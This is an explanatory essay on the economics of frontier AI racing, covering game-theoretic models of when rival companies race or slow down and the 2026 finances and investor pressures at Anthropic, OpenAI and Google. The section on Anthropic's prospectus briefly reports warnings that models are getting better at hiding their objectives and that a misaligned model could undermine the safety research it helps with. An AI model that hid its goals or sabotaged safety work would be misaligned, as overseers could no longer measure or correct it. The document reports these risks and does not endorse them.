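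Companies may rush or wait too long, depending on how likely the technology is to be unsafe. In one version of the model, an unsafe technology costs its seller as much as a safe one earns in a period, and an early mover keeps 80 percent of the market. Companies may then rush when the chance that the technology is unsafe is between 50 and about 62 percent, and may wait too long when it is between about 62 and 73 percent. Above 73 percent they wait, which also maximises their joint profit. These ranges assume that when two outcomes are possible, the companies settle on the one that is better for both.

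Waiting too long is a much smaller worry for catastrophes, because a company can learn from a rival's failed product only if it survives the failure. "Too long" here also means longer than is best for the companies' joint profit. When the harm to society is large, society usually does best in this model if both companies test first. The result is more relevant to a chatbot that gives bad legal advice, where companies can learn what to avoid from a lawsuit against a rival.

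### How much of the speed comes from the race

A race can make companies move too fast, but the models above give little indication of how much slower they would move without one. Gan (2026) tries to estimate this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* by adding rivals to the model of compute described earlier. The paper covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI models and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

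Three companies each choose how much of their compute to spend on capability research. Each spends 5 percent on safety and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, one company wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. Finishing the takeoff period earlier improves a company's odds of winning.

Most of the inputs are assumptions. The 18-month takeoff at full speed and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that companies at full speed devote half of their compute to capability research, that compute doubles every six months, and that companies discount future money at 3 percent a year. Gan then calculates how strong competitive pressure would have to be for three racing companies to choose to use half of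 their compute this way. At that strength, a company one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other would have a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, instead of 33 percent.

To see what drives the speed, Gan asks when a company would accept one more month of delay. Let *V* now be the amount by which a month's delay at all three companies lowers *H*, the hazard added up over the takeoff period. If one common rule governed all three, they would accept the month whenever

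*V* ≥ *r*

where *r* is the cost of getting their money a month later, 0.25 percent. The prize does not matter to the group, since one of them wins it either way.

A company that decides alone sees a smaller benefit and a larger cost. With *N* companies, its own delay lowers the industry's hazard by only *V*/*N*. That still protects every company's value, but it counts only the protection of its own. The delay also costs it some of its chance at the prize, so it accepts the month only if

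*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + κ(*N* − 1)*q*/*N*

or, multiplying by *N*,

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)*q*

Here κ is competitive pressure, 0.075 per month, and *q* is the prize's share of the industry's value, 0.5. With three companies, the right-hand side is 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent. A month's delay must therefore add 33 times as much safety to be worthwhile for a racing company as it would if the three companies decided together.

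Two forces produce this gap. One is an externality, because each company ignores the danger to its rivals' value. The other is the contest for the prize. Gan removes each in turn, and repeats the exercise with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed:

| | Compute for capability research (75% case) | Chance of catastrophe (75% case) | Compute for capability research (25% case) | Chance of catastrophe (25% case) |
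|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Race without the contest | 0.33% | 12% | 5.2% | about 10% |
| Race without the externality | 3.1% | 33% | 3.1% | about 8% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% | 0.72% | 4% |

In the 75 percent case, the common rule lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to 69. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule (75 − 12 = 63 of 69 percentage points). If the externality is removed first, removing the contest closes only 39 percent (33 − 6 = 27 points). The order matters because the two effects multiply. A company that ignores its rivals' losses gives three times as much weight to every gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap.

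In the 25 percent case, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap if it is counted first and 20 percent if it is counted second, for an average of 44 percent. When the danger is lower, a month of delay is worth less, so less competition is needed to explain why companies refuse to delay. If the risk is below about 12 percent, impatience and the externality would make companies spend more than half of their compute on research even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median risks of 5 to 10 percent. Gan expects the risk during a full-speed takeoff to be higher than these general estimates, but someone who accepts them should doubt that the contest is the main reason companies move so fast.

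The result also depends on the discount rate, since investors in risky companies usually want a return of more than 3 percent a year. At 10 percent, the term *Nr* would be 2.5 percent instead of 0.75, so the contest would have to account for 5.8 percentage points of the 8.3 instead of 7.5. Because Gan chose κ to produce the assumed speed, the model shows how strong competition would have to be for companies that understood the danger to still choose to go this fast. It cannot show that competition is that strong.

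The 69 months probably overstate how long the companies would wait, even under a common rule. In the model, they have no customer revenue and no expenses during takeoff, so waiting costs them only the 3 percent a year. A common rule that could delay the end of takeoff by at most 12 months would lower the risk from 75 to 47 percent. However, the rule serves only the companies' joint interest. The calculation does not include the public's losses from a catastrophe, its gains from better AI, or foreign rivals.

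Companies in Gan's model become more reckless as their number grows, whereas those in Polborn's earlier model do not if the loss from a catastrophe would exceed the value of the prize. In Gan's model, two companies spend 11 percent of their compute on capability research and face a 53 percent risk of catastrophe. Four spend 95 percent, the most the model allows, and face an 81 percent risk. In these calculations, an extra company adds danger only by changing how fast the companies go. If each company instead adds its own fixed share of danger, competition has its greatest effect with three companies, but total risk still rises with each added company up to five, the most Gan calculated.

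More safety research reduces risk less when companies are free to choose their speed. If all three companies had to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of their compute, they would feel safer and speed up, raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent. With the same amount of safety research and a common rule on speed, it would be 4 percent.

If every company shared all its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, so they would have no reason to race. Research by one company would bring both the rewards and the danger closer for all of them. Gan shows that the companies would then slow to the same pace as under a common rule. But they would have to publish everything immediately, since even a short lag would give the discoverer a head start. The model also covers only the danger from AI that its developers cannot control. It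 leaves out the risk that published findings about dangerous capabilities could help people who want to misuse them.

Restraint by one company achieves less. If one of the three cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, the others slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. Most of that fall happens because the careful company stops adding to the danger, and the risk would drop to about 61 percent even if its rivals did not react. UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful result from a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which rivals should slow down when one company convincingly commits to caution. In Gan's model they may slow down or speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with what companies keep if they lose it. Either way, restraint greatly reduces a company's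 own chance of winning the prize, which by Gan's formula would fall from 33 percent to about 1 percent.

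## When rivals seeking profit would slow down on their own

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the Bloomberg journalist Emily Chang asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause on bigger models if all the other big AI companies would join. He answered "I think so," according to the blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). In another session, Hassabis said a slightly slower pace might be good for society. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* quotes Amodei's reply that this "would be better for the world".

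Amodei added that an agreement "where they slow down and we slow down" was very hard to enforce. By "they" he meant geopolitical adversaries, as the World Economic Forum's transcript shows. If the United States stopped selling China advanced chips, he said, the race would be between him and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out".

That confidence is hard to reconcile with models in which each company speeds up because its rivals do. But in some of those models, including the one by Armstrong and colleagues, each company chooses once and cannot respond to what the others do. Real companies can watch their rivals, slow down as long as the others do, and speed up again if the others speed up. If a catastrophe would end everyone's profits, selfish companies might restrain one another this way without a formal agreement, which antitrust law might not allow.

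### How much trust restraint takes

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by the OpenAI researchers Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, sets out five conditions that favor this kind of cooperation. A company is more likely to be careful if it trusts its rivals to be careful too, if they all gain a lot from being careful together, and if it loses little by being careful alone. It also helps if exploiting a careful rival brings little extra profit and if everyone loses heavily when nobody is careful.

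In the earlier example, two companies earn 6 each if both are careful and 3 each if both are fast, and one that is careful alone earns 1. If going fast against a careful rival pays 5, a company that gives its rival a probability *p* of being careful should be careful itself if

6*p* + 1(1 − *p*) > 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*)

which requires *p* to be above two thirds. If a catastrophe became more likely, so that two fast companies earned only 2 each, *p* would need to be above one half. The same is true if being careful alone paid 2 instead of 1.

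Askell and colleagues expected cooperation to be harder when the leading companies are close together, because each then gains more by exploiting a rival's caution. They thought companies could build trust by opening up gradually, since cheating at any one step would gain them little. They warned that although companies have more reason to cooperate when they deal with each other repeatedly, very rapid progress could leave them facing something closer to a one-time choice.

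### When two companies do better by pacing

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two companies that can change speed at any moment. Speed ranges from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and a company's capability is the sum of its past speeds. Safety, which combines safety research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed *g* below 1. A catastrophe can happen only when the more capable company is above the level that safety has reached. The risk can rise with the gap, and a catastrophe permanently ends both companies' profits.

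A company's profit grows at a rate α for each unit of its own capability and shrinks at a rate β for each unit of its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both companies earn more when both advance equally. Suppose that α is 0.5, β is 0.3, and a racing company adds one unit of capability a year. If both companies race, their profits grow by α − β, or 20 percent a year. Now suppose that both companies' capability starts level with safety work, which advances by *g* = 0.5 units a year. If both pace, meaning that they slow down so that safety work can keep up, each adds half a unit of capability a year and their profits grow by 10 percent a year.

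Now let *r* be the rate at which the companies discount future profit, and suppose racing brings a constant hazard λ. Measured in years of current profit, each company's future is worth

pacing: 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β))

racing: 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ)

The hazard works like an extra discount rate, because each year it removes that share of the profits the companies can still expect. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if

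λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

With these numbers the threshold is 0.1, or about a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in each year of racing. Racing adds 10 percentage points of growth, so a rival seeking profit would race only if the yearly risk from racing were lower than that.

When the hazard starts low and rises as capability pulls ahead, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing worth the same. For example, if the hazard starts at zero and rises by 0.1 with each year of racing, the effective hazard is 0.22 for companies that discount at 30 percent a year. It is 0.17 for companies that discount at 50 percent, because they care less about the later, more dangerous years.

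Two companies that would both be better off pacing may still race. Suppose one company is slightly ahead, level with safety, and its rival races whatever happens. If the leader slows to speed *g*, it removes the hazard until the rival catches up. But it gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α, or 25 percentage points a year. It loses more than the 10 points in the earlier comparison because its rival does not slow down in return. Against such a rival, the leader slows down only if the hazard is above 0.25. Above that level, always racing stops being an equilibrium. The table shows the three regions for companies that discount at 30 percent a year:

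| Hazard per year | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 5 | Racing only |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 5 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 5 | Pacing only |

In the middle region, a company's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If each company expects that speeding up would make the other race for good, both do best to keep to the slower pace. If each expects the other to race regardless, neither slows down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down against such a rival ends up only 1.5 percent worse off than if it had kept racing, but a company that cares only about profit would still choose to race.

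The comparison assumes that capability and safety start out level. If capability is already well ahead, companies that pause to let safety catch up earn no growth in the meantime and still face the hazard from the models they have built. With a hazard of 0.2, two equally capable companies would pause only if safety needed less than about 19 months to catch up. Otherwise they would keep racing, even though they would have kept capability in step with safety if the two had started level.

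Faster safety research makes restraint more attractive. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, one threshold falls from 0.1 to 0.02 and the other from 0.25 to 0.05, because pacing companies can then move almost as fast as racing ones. Gan found, however, that companies required to do more safety research sped up, which undid part of the benefit. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research raises the speed at which companies face no danger.

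The thresholds show when restraint is profitable for the companies, which count only their own lost profits. At a hazard of 0.09 a year, just below the lower threshold, they would race, even though five years of racing would bring a 36 percent chance of catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would pace more readily if they took any account of society's losses.

The growth rates in the example are also low for this industry. Amodei said at Davos that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold in each of the previous two years. If racing doubled both companies' profits every year, the lower threshold would be 0.35, a 29 percent chance of catastrophe each year. This calculation is only a rough guide, because nobody can double profits forever and much of the growth comes from customers adopting models that already exist. But it suggests that two companies in a booming market might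 keep racing at levels of risk that would make them slow down in a mature one.

### How far they go before they stop

Two months earlier, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) modeled how far two companies would push a dangerous technology before stopping for good. In the model, only further development is dangerous. Once both companies stop, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

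A company wants to continue as long as the percentage gain in its profit from going further exceeds the hazard. If the companies see each other's decisions immediately, the technology always ends up between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is where a company would stop if its rival had never started. The ceiling is where a company that is level with its rival would stop if it believed the rival was about to stop too. Below the ceiling, a company with that belief wants to continue because it expects to pull ahead.

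Neither company goes past the ceiling, because beyond it a company whose rival had stopped would want to stop too. Either company can therefore stop first, knowing that the other will see this and follow. The same reasoning applies to more than two companies.

The ceiling can still be so high that rivals slow down far too late. In one of the paper's examples, progress makes a company's product 30 percent more valuable each year. For two companies that are level, the market share they could win by pulling ahead is worth another 50 percent a year. The hazard starts at 0.2 per year and grows continuously at 40 percent a year. The companies reach the ceiling after about three and a half years, when the hazard is 0.8 and the chance that a catastrophe has already happened is 78 percent. They reach the floor after 1.9 years, when that chance is 44 percent. If market share did not depend on capability,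 they would stop after one year, when it is 22 percent.

Stopping is also less attractive if the danger continues afterwards, as it would if people could misuse models that are already public. A company then compares its gain from continuing with

λ′/(*r* + λ)

where λ′ is how fast further development raises the hazard. Suppose *r* is 0.1 and another year of development raises the hazard by 0.1. With a hazard of 0.1, a company stops if its profit would grow by less than 50 percent a year. With a hazard of 0.3, it stops only if growth would be less than 25 percent. A company that could grow by 40 percent would therefore stop in the safer world and continue in the more dangerous one. Fudenberg and Koh call this the "nothing left to lose" effect.

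### Hidden models

Mutual restraint depends on each company noticing when the other speeds up. AI companies use their newest models internally before they release them, so a rival may see only older models. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a company can use this lag to race in secret. If it hides its progress for a year, it gains a lead equal to half a year of racing before its rival can respond. The company keeps earning extra profit from that lead even after the rival starts racing.

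The higher the hazard, the longer the lag at which pacing can last. With the numbers used above and a discount rate of 30 percent, the longest such lag is about 4 months at a hazard of 0.11, 8 months at 0.12, 22 months at 0.15, and more than four and a half years at 0.2. Above 0.25, pacing can last at any lag, and below 0.1 it cannot last even with no lag. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when pacing is only slightly better than racing. These limits assume that the top speed never changes. If AI speeds up AI research, a company can build a much larger lead in four months of undetected racing.

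Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, follow their internal work. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as writing that "everyone at the frontier" agrees that third parties should test AI systems. However, testing a finished model shortly before its release would reveal a secret race only near its end, while an evaluator working inside the company could notice it much earlier.

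### When more transparency makes things worse

A company may also doubt that its rival would ever stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh define trust as the probability that a rival is rational rather than the kind of company that never stops. When trust is low, both companies race in every equilibrium until disaster strikes. When trust is moderate, they may stop together or race forever. When trust is high, a company gains by stopping first if its rival seems likely to keep racing, which limits the chance that two rational companies race forever.

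Better transparency has two opposite effects. It rewards a company that stops first, because a rational rival finds out sooner and follows. But it also tempts a company that has agreed to stop on a certain date to keep racing until it sees that its rival has stopped. Waiting to check means many more months of danger when companies learn of each other's actions slowly, but adds little danger when they learn quickly. If both companies decide to check, neither stops.

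The next table uses the paper's main example, in which racing brings a hazard of 1 a year, or a 63 percent chance of catastrophe within a year. Trust is 1 in 12. The values are again in years of current profit.

| Average time to learn that a rival has stopped | Stop on an agreed date | Race until the rival is seen to stop | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
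| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 3 months | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

With a delay of three years, companies can agree on a date to stop and keep to it, because stopping is worth more than checking. With a delay of one year, checking is worth more, so the agreement fails. Stopping first is still worth less than racing forever, so both companies race. With a delay of three months, stopping first is worth more than racing forever, so one company can stop and the other will follow. Delays are harmful between about 7 and 28 months.

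This is a weak argument against transparency because it applies only to a narrow range of trust. In the example, faster news can destroy an agreement only if trust is between about 7 and 12 percent, or between 34 and 42 percent if the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1. At higher levels of trust, faster news only helps. But companies that doubt each other may need to move to fast and reliable monitoring in one step, since a modest improvement could leave them worse off.

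### Does the industry of 2026 fit?

Trust between the companies appears to be growing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording. Askell and colleagues had argued that companies often need to know they share a concern before they can start cooperating, and the petition makes the concern public. But Fortune (2026) notes that it did not ask any company to slow down now, and most signatories do not decide how fast their companies develop AI.

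Hassabis's answer at Davos describes a company that would rather be careful if its rivals were. That is closer to the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Axios and Transformer both describe the situation. His answer is weak evidence because he lost nothing by giving it, and a company that planned to race would also want its rivals to believe it would join a pause.

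The assumption of two companies fits the AI industry badly. There are five best-known American companies, and Axios reports that Chinese models whose weights anyone can download are closing the gap. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, the hazard depends on whichever company is furthest ahead, so it continues if even one company refuses to stop. If a company estimates that each of its four rivals has an independent 90 percent chance of following its lead, the chance that all four follow is 66 percent. With nine rivals, it is 39 percent. If some do not follow, the company that stopped may lose the market to them, as in Gan's model.

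The assumption that everyone knows the hazard is even less realistic. The companies' leaders disagree about how soon the most dangerous systems will arrive. At Davos, Amodei said that AI might do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months, and that he found it hard to see how AI that matches people at everything could take more than a few years. Hassabis stood by his earlier estimate of a 50 percent chance that AI will have all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade.

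Such disagreements can end restraint even between two companies that trust each other. Suppose one believes that racing brings a hazard of 0.2 a year, and the other believes it is 0.05. The first would prefer to pace. The second expects racing to be worth at least 6.7 years of profit whatever its rival does, and pacing to be worth 5, so it races. To change its mind, it would need evidence that the danger is greater than it thinks. Better monitoring would not help, because it already trusts its rival.

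## What investors and spending commitments demand

Unlike the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's models, a real frontier AI company has lenders, shareholders, and bills that fall due whether or not it grows. It needs data centers, which take years to build, and the firms that build them want a customer to commit first. So it signs contracts for compute years ahead, and it still has to make the payments if it later holds back a model.

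### What fixed payments change

Suppose a company has revenue of $1.5 billion a week, and delaying a model for safety tests reduces that by 10 percent, or $150 million. If the company owes $1.3 billion a week for compute, the delay cuts its margin (revenue minus those payments) by 75 percent, from $200 million to $50 million. If it owes $0.5 billion, the delay cuts its margin by 15 percent, from $1 billion to $850 million.

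The first drop looks far worse, but the company loses the same $150 million in both cases. It has to make the payments whether or not it delays, so an owner who cared only about total profit would weigh the delay the same however much the company owed. Large commitments affect the decision when the company might run out of money, or when it needs more money from people who judge it by its margin or its growth.

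Growth matters because the payments usually rise. If the company's payments double to $2.6 billion a week within a year, its revenue has to grow by 73 percent to cover them. If delays hold growth to 50 percent, the company falls short by $350 million a week, or about $18 billion a year, and has to borrow, sell shares or cut spending.

If a company that is short of compute postpones a training run, though, it can use the chips to serve more customers with its older models. The delay may therefore cost it less than one would expect from its contracts.

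### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can afford

Anthropic is contractually bound to spend far more than its customers are bound to buy from it. Kahn reports that about 80 percent of Anthropic's $16.28 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use. In June, customers were bound by contract to buy only about $10.8 billion more. In its October filing, Anthropic put its commitments at $475 billion or more for cloud computing, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases. To pay for them, the company told investors, "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

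A week later, Anthropic added its results for July to September. Revenue rose 47 percent from the previous quarter to $17.0 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). But an operating profit of $974 million turned into an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company, which attributed the change mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Compute rented this way costs significantly more than compute under long contracts, so a company that commits to too little pays a premium when demand arrives. If it commits to too much, it has to find customers for the excess later.

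By November, Anthropic's commitments had reached $895.4 billion, which Rijo describes as stretching over two decades. Spread evenly over 20 years, they would come to about $45 billion a year, well below Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. If most of the money fell due within ten years, they would come to about $90 billion a year, more than that revenue.

For now, Anthropic could survive a long delay. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover operating expenses at the third-quarter rate for about two years without any revenue. In November it sold shares to the public for $81.3 billion and placed another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Even if the company received all of this, it would have less than 30 percent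 of what it has promised to spend, and the rest would have to come from customers or new investors.

The share price depends on growth too. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, puts Anthropic's value at the offering at $1.5 trillion. If investors will eventually pay 20 times yearly profit, and Anthropic keeps 30 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, it needs $250 billion of revenue a year to justify that value, nearly four times its third-quarter rate. Missing this target would disappoint investors who had paid for the growth in advance, but it would not put the company in default, as missing a payment could.

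OpenAI is in a weaker position:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | 47% | almost 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | profit of about $2.5 billion | loss of about $10.9 billion |
| Money available | $146.6 billion in September, before the share offering | $130 billion in December |

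Anthropic's adjusted result leaves out stock-based pay and the donation charges. OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from press reports, including EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026). *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below its internal target. OpenAI expects to use $45 billion of cash in 2026. At that pace its $130 billion would last almost three years, so it too could withstand a delay of a few months. It would have more difficulty with several such delays or a long period without growth.

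Google's advertising profits would let it pay its bills even if a model were late. Even so, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* mentions that Google plans to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout. Google does not seem noticeably slower than its two rivals, which it should be if the need to satisfy outside investors were the main reason for speed. It released a well-received model in late November and is taking market share, according to Forlini. Competition can push even a company with plenty of money to move faster, perhaps especially one whose advertising business chatbots could damage.

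### Who could push for an early release

**Venture investors** buy shares before a company is listed, usually over several rounds, and can refuse to join the next one. They have put more than $180 billion into OpenAI, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026). In September, OpenAI was seeking another $30 billion (Rao, 2026, *OpenAI hopes to raise $30B in new funding round*). By December, it was struggling to raise $20 billion, even after lowering its proposed valuation. Forlini suggests slowing revenue growth as one reason.

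This is the clearest case of investors using their power, but they were reacting to slow growth, and nothing in these reports suggests that they asked OpenAI to release anything sooner. They might refuse again if a safety delay slowed growth as much, or if a hasty release did, since part of OpenAI's trouble was that customers disliked its newest model.

**Cloud and chip suppliers** can also be shareholders. Amazon and Google both sell compute to Anthropic and own part of it. They could refuse to supply more compute or charge more for it, but their shares may carry no votes, since Anthropic's prospectus describes the holders of its non-voting shares as mainly strategic business partners. A short delay in releasing a model would cost these suppliers little, because Anthropic would still owe them much of the money, including about $121.3 billion it has committed to Google's cloud. Google could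 gain from a delay, since it sells a competing model. There is no public sign that either company has pressed Anthropic to release a model.

Suppliers need their customers to keep growing. When news of OpenAI's flat revenue came out on December 4, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12 percent. Nvidia's fell 8 percent, although its chief executive had also faced a difficult Senate hearing the day before. A supplier that has built data centers for one AI company has reason to worry about a slowdown long before that company misses a payment.

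**Lenders** have no vote, but they can set conditions on a loan and seize assets if the borrower stops paying. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, reconstructed from press reports before the prospectus became public, describes a chip lease of about $36 billion that financiers were dividing among several lenders. A lender gets the same repayment whether the borrower wins the AI race or comes third, so it has little to gain from a gamble and a lot to lose from a disaster that bankrupts the borrower. It would object to a pause long enough to threaten repayment, but probably not to a month of tests.

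Convertible notes are loans that the lender can exchange for shares, so their holders do gain if the company succeeds. As Anthropic's value rose, so did the value of its notes, and the company had to record the increase as a loss. This non-cash charge made up most of its $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter. There is no public record of lenders of either kind trying to influence a release.

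Public shareholders cannot outvote Anthropic's founders, who together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A trust with no financial stake in the company can choose most of the directors. But shareholders can sell their shares, and a lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money and pay employees in stock. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that if the company makes safety decisions that hurt its profits, the share price will react and investors will have reasons to pressure the company.

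The first test came on November 30, 11 days after the listing, when Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. That added about $100 billion to the value of a company worth roughly $1.5 trillion.

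Investors may have been buying because they thought Anthropic was ahead, rather than to reward caution. Over the same weekend, rumors had spread that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to defeat encryption. On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Amodei's essay also proposed laws that would slow Anthropic's rivals. The delay itself was modest, and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Amodei as still calling a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

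A share price is also a poor measure of what a delay costs. In the invented example, a six-week delay would cost $900 million in sales, less than 0.1% of the company's $1.5 trillion value. The share price would move noticeably only if investors changed their minds about who will lead the industry. A company that is clearly ahead may therefore be able to delay without a fall in its share price, but investors could see the same delay as an excuse if the company were falling behind.

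News about growth has had a more predictable effect. When Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came out, Mowshowitz estimated from prediction markets that the company's expected value fell by about 4 percent, because a 45 percent rise in three months (47 percent in the final figures) was not good enough. The share price has swung widely since the listing. The shares closed their first day up 17 percent, the Associated Press reported, and fell below the offer price within a week, according to Fortune. By December 4 they were 45 percent above the offer price. With swings this large, one day's rise of 7 percent is very weak evidence about safety.

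OpenAI has put off its own listing. It filed confidentially in June, according to Estrada (2026) in *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, but in September Altman told Fortune that "given everything happening with safety" it was the wrong time, and that OpenAI felt no pressure to go public. Garfinkle thinks the fears are valid but wonders whether it is easier to talk about an apocalypse than about present concerns. Revenue was one present concern, since in October OpenAI reported an annualized figure $20 billion below what it had told investors a month earlier, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. Safety and revenue may both explain the delay, but the delay alone does not show which mattered more.

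**Employees paid in stock** have more direct influence than most investors because they train and test the models. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, though the typical employee probably has much less. A 10 percent fall in the share price would cost the average holder $4.4 million. Each of the seven founders has more than $20 billion and would lose over $2 billion. Tallarita warns that founders and employees could together neutralize the trust during a dispute about a release.

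So far, the visible pressure from employees has instead been for safety. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety, and Altman was referring to the alarm that followed when he called it a bad time to list OpenAI. No investor is known to have had that much effect on the debate. Wealth may also make dissent easier, since someone with several million dollars can afford to resign. But employees could sell at most 10 percent of their holdings on the first day of trading, so most of that wealth still depended on the share price.

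### What Anthropic told investors about extinction

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern shared by people inside the company. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warns that increasingly autonomous systems could act harmfully on a large scale without human intervention. Claude writes much of Anthropic's code and does some of its safety research, so the company warns that a misaligned model could undermine that work. It adds that models have become better at hiding their objectives, which may make their alignment harder to measure.

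Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the danger. He complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering, and understates how much Anthropic is willing to pay for safety. He writes that the company wants to claim a big mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business.

The first complaint is partly fair. Risks of all kinds take up about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages, and human extinction appears alongside a dispute with the Pentagon and damage to Amodei's reputation. Investors read that AI "could" be catastrophic, whereas Amodei has publicly put the chance that it destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. But companies use "could" for almost every risk in a prospectus, and The State of AI, a news site, points out that warnings there carry legal liability, unlike those in an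 essay or an interview. The warnings also protect the company, because a shareholder who bought after reading about a danger will find it harder to sue if it happens.

The complaint about the cost of safety matters more for a future release decision. If investors expect expensive delays when they buy, the price already reflects them and the next delay should not lower it much, whereas each delay is bad news to investors who expected a normal business. Anthropic stated on the cover that it is a public benefit corporation, and Amodei said on the day of the listing that the company "will not bend to either business nor political pressure", but neither statement estimates how much growth investors might have to give up.

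Being listed also forces a company to keep its disclosures up to date. In the November amendment, for example, Anthropic added that it might soon reach its own threshold for progress dramatically accelerated by AI. Outsiders can use such information to judge the danger. But securities law exists to protect investors' money, so a company has to disclose a risk to other people only if it could also hurt the company.

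### Would shareholders prefer a safer company?

Markets can punish a company much more easily for risking its own bankruptcy than for risking everyone's lives. Shareholders have some reason to want caution if a disaster would ruin the company. In September, Semafor asked *How do you price the end of the world?*, and one answer is that a share price can't reflect it. If an investor sells Anthropic because AI might kill everyone, and buys shares in a supermarket chain instead, extinction would still kill her and make the supermarket shares worthless. Her fear gives her a reason to want safer AI, but no financial reason to prefer one share to another.

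Investors who own shares across the whole market have more reason to want caution than those who own only the AI company. The $5 billion delay described earlier would cut the chance of a $20 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. An investor with 1 percent of the AI company and nothing else pays $50 million for the delay and avoids $15 million in expected losses, so she opposes it. If a fund owns 1 percent of every large company, and half of the disaster's cost would fall on those companies, the fund also pays $50 million but avoids $100 million in expected losses (1 percent of 0.001 × $10 trillion), so it should support the delay.

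Such a fund also gains little when one AI company takes customers from another, because it owns both. Axios expects most institutional investors to spread their money across the large AI companies. If these investors made the companies' decisions, much of the competition that drives the race in Gan's model would disappear. At Anthropic, however, they would have to persuade seven founders who hold most of the votes, each of whom has a fortune in that one company.

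## Company structures meant to resist profit pressure

A fund that owns shares in every large company may want an AI company to slow down, but the AI company's directors do not have to take that into account. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, argued in a Delaware court that Meta's directors had raised its profits by harming the wider economy, which hurt shareholders like him with shares in many companies. The judge dismissed the case in 2024. Under Delaware law, which governs most large American companies, directors look after the value of shareholders' stake in that one company, whatever else the shareholders own.

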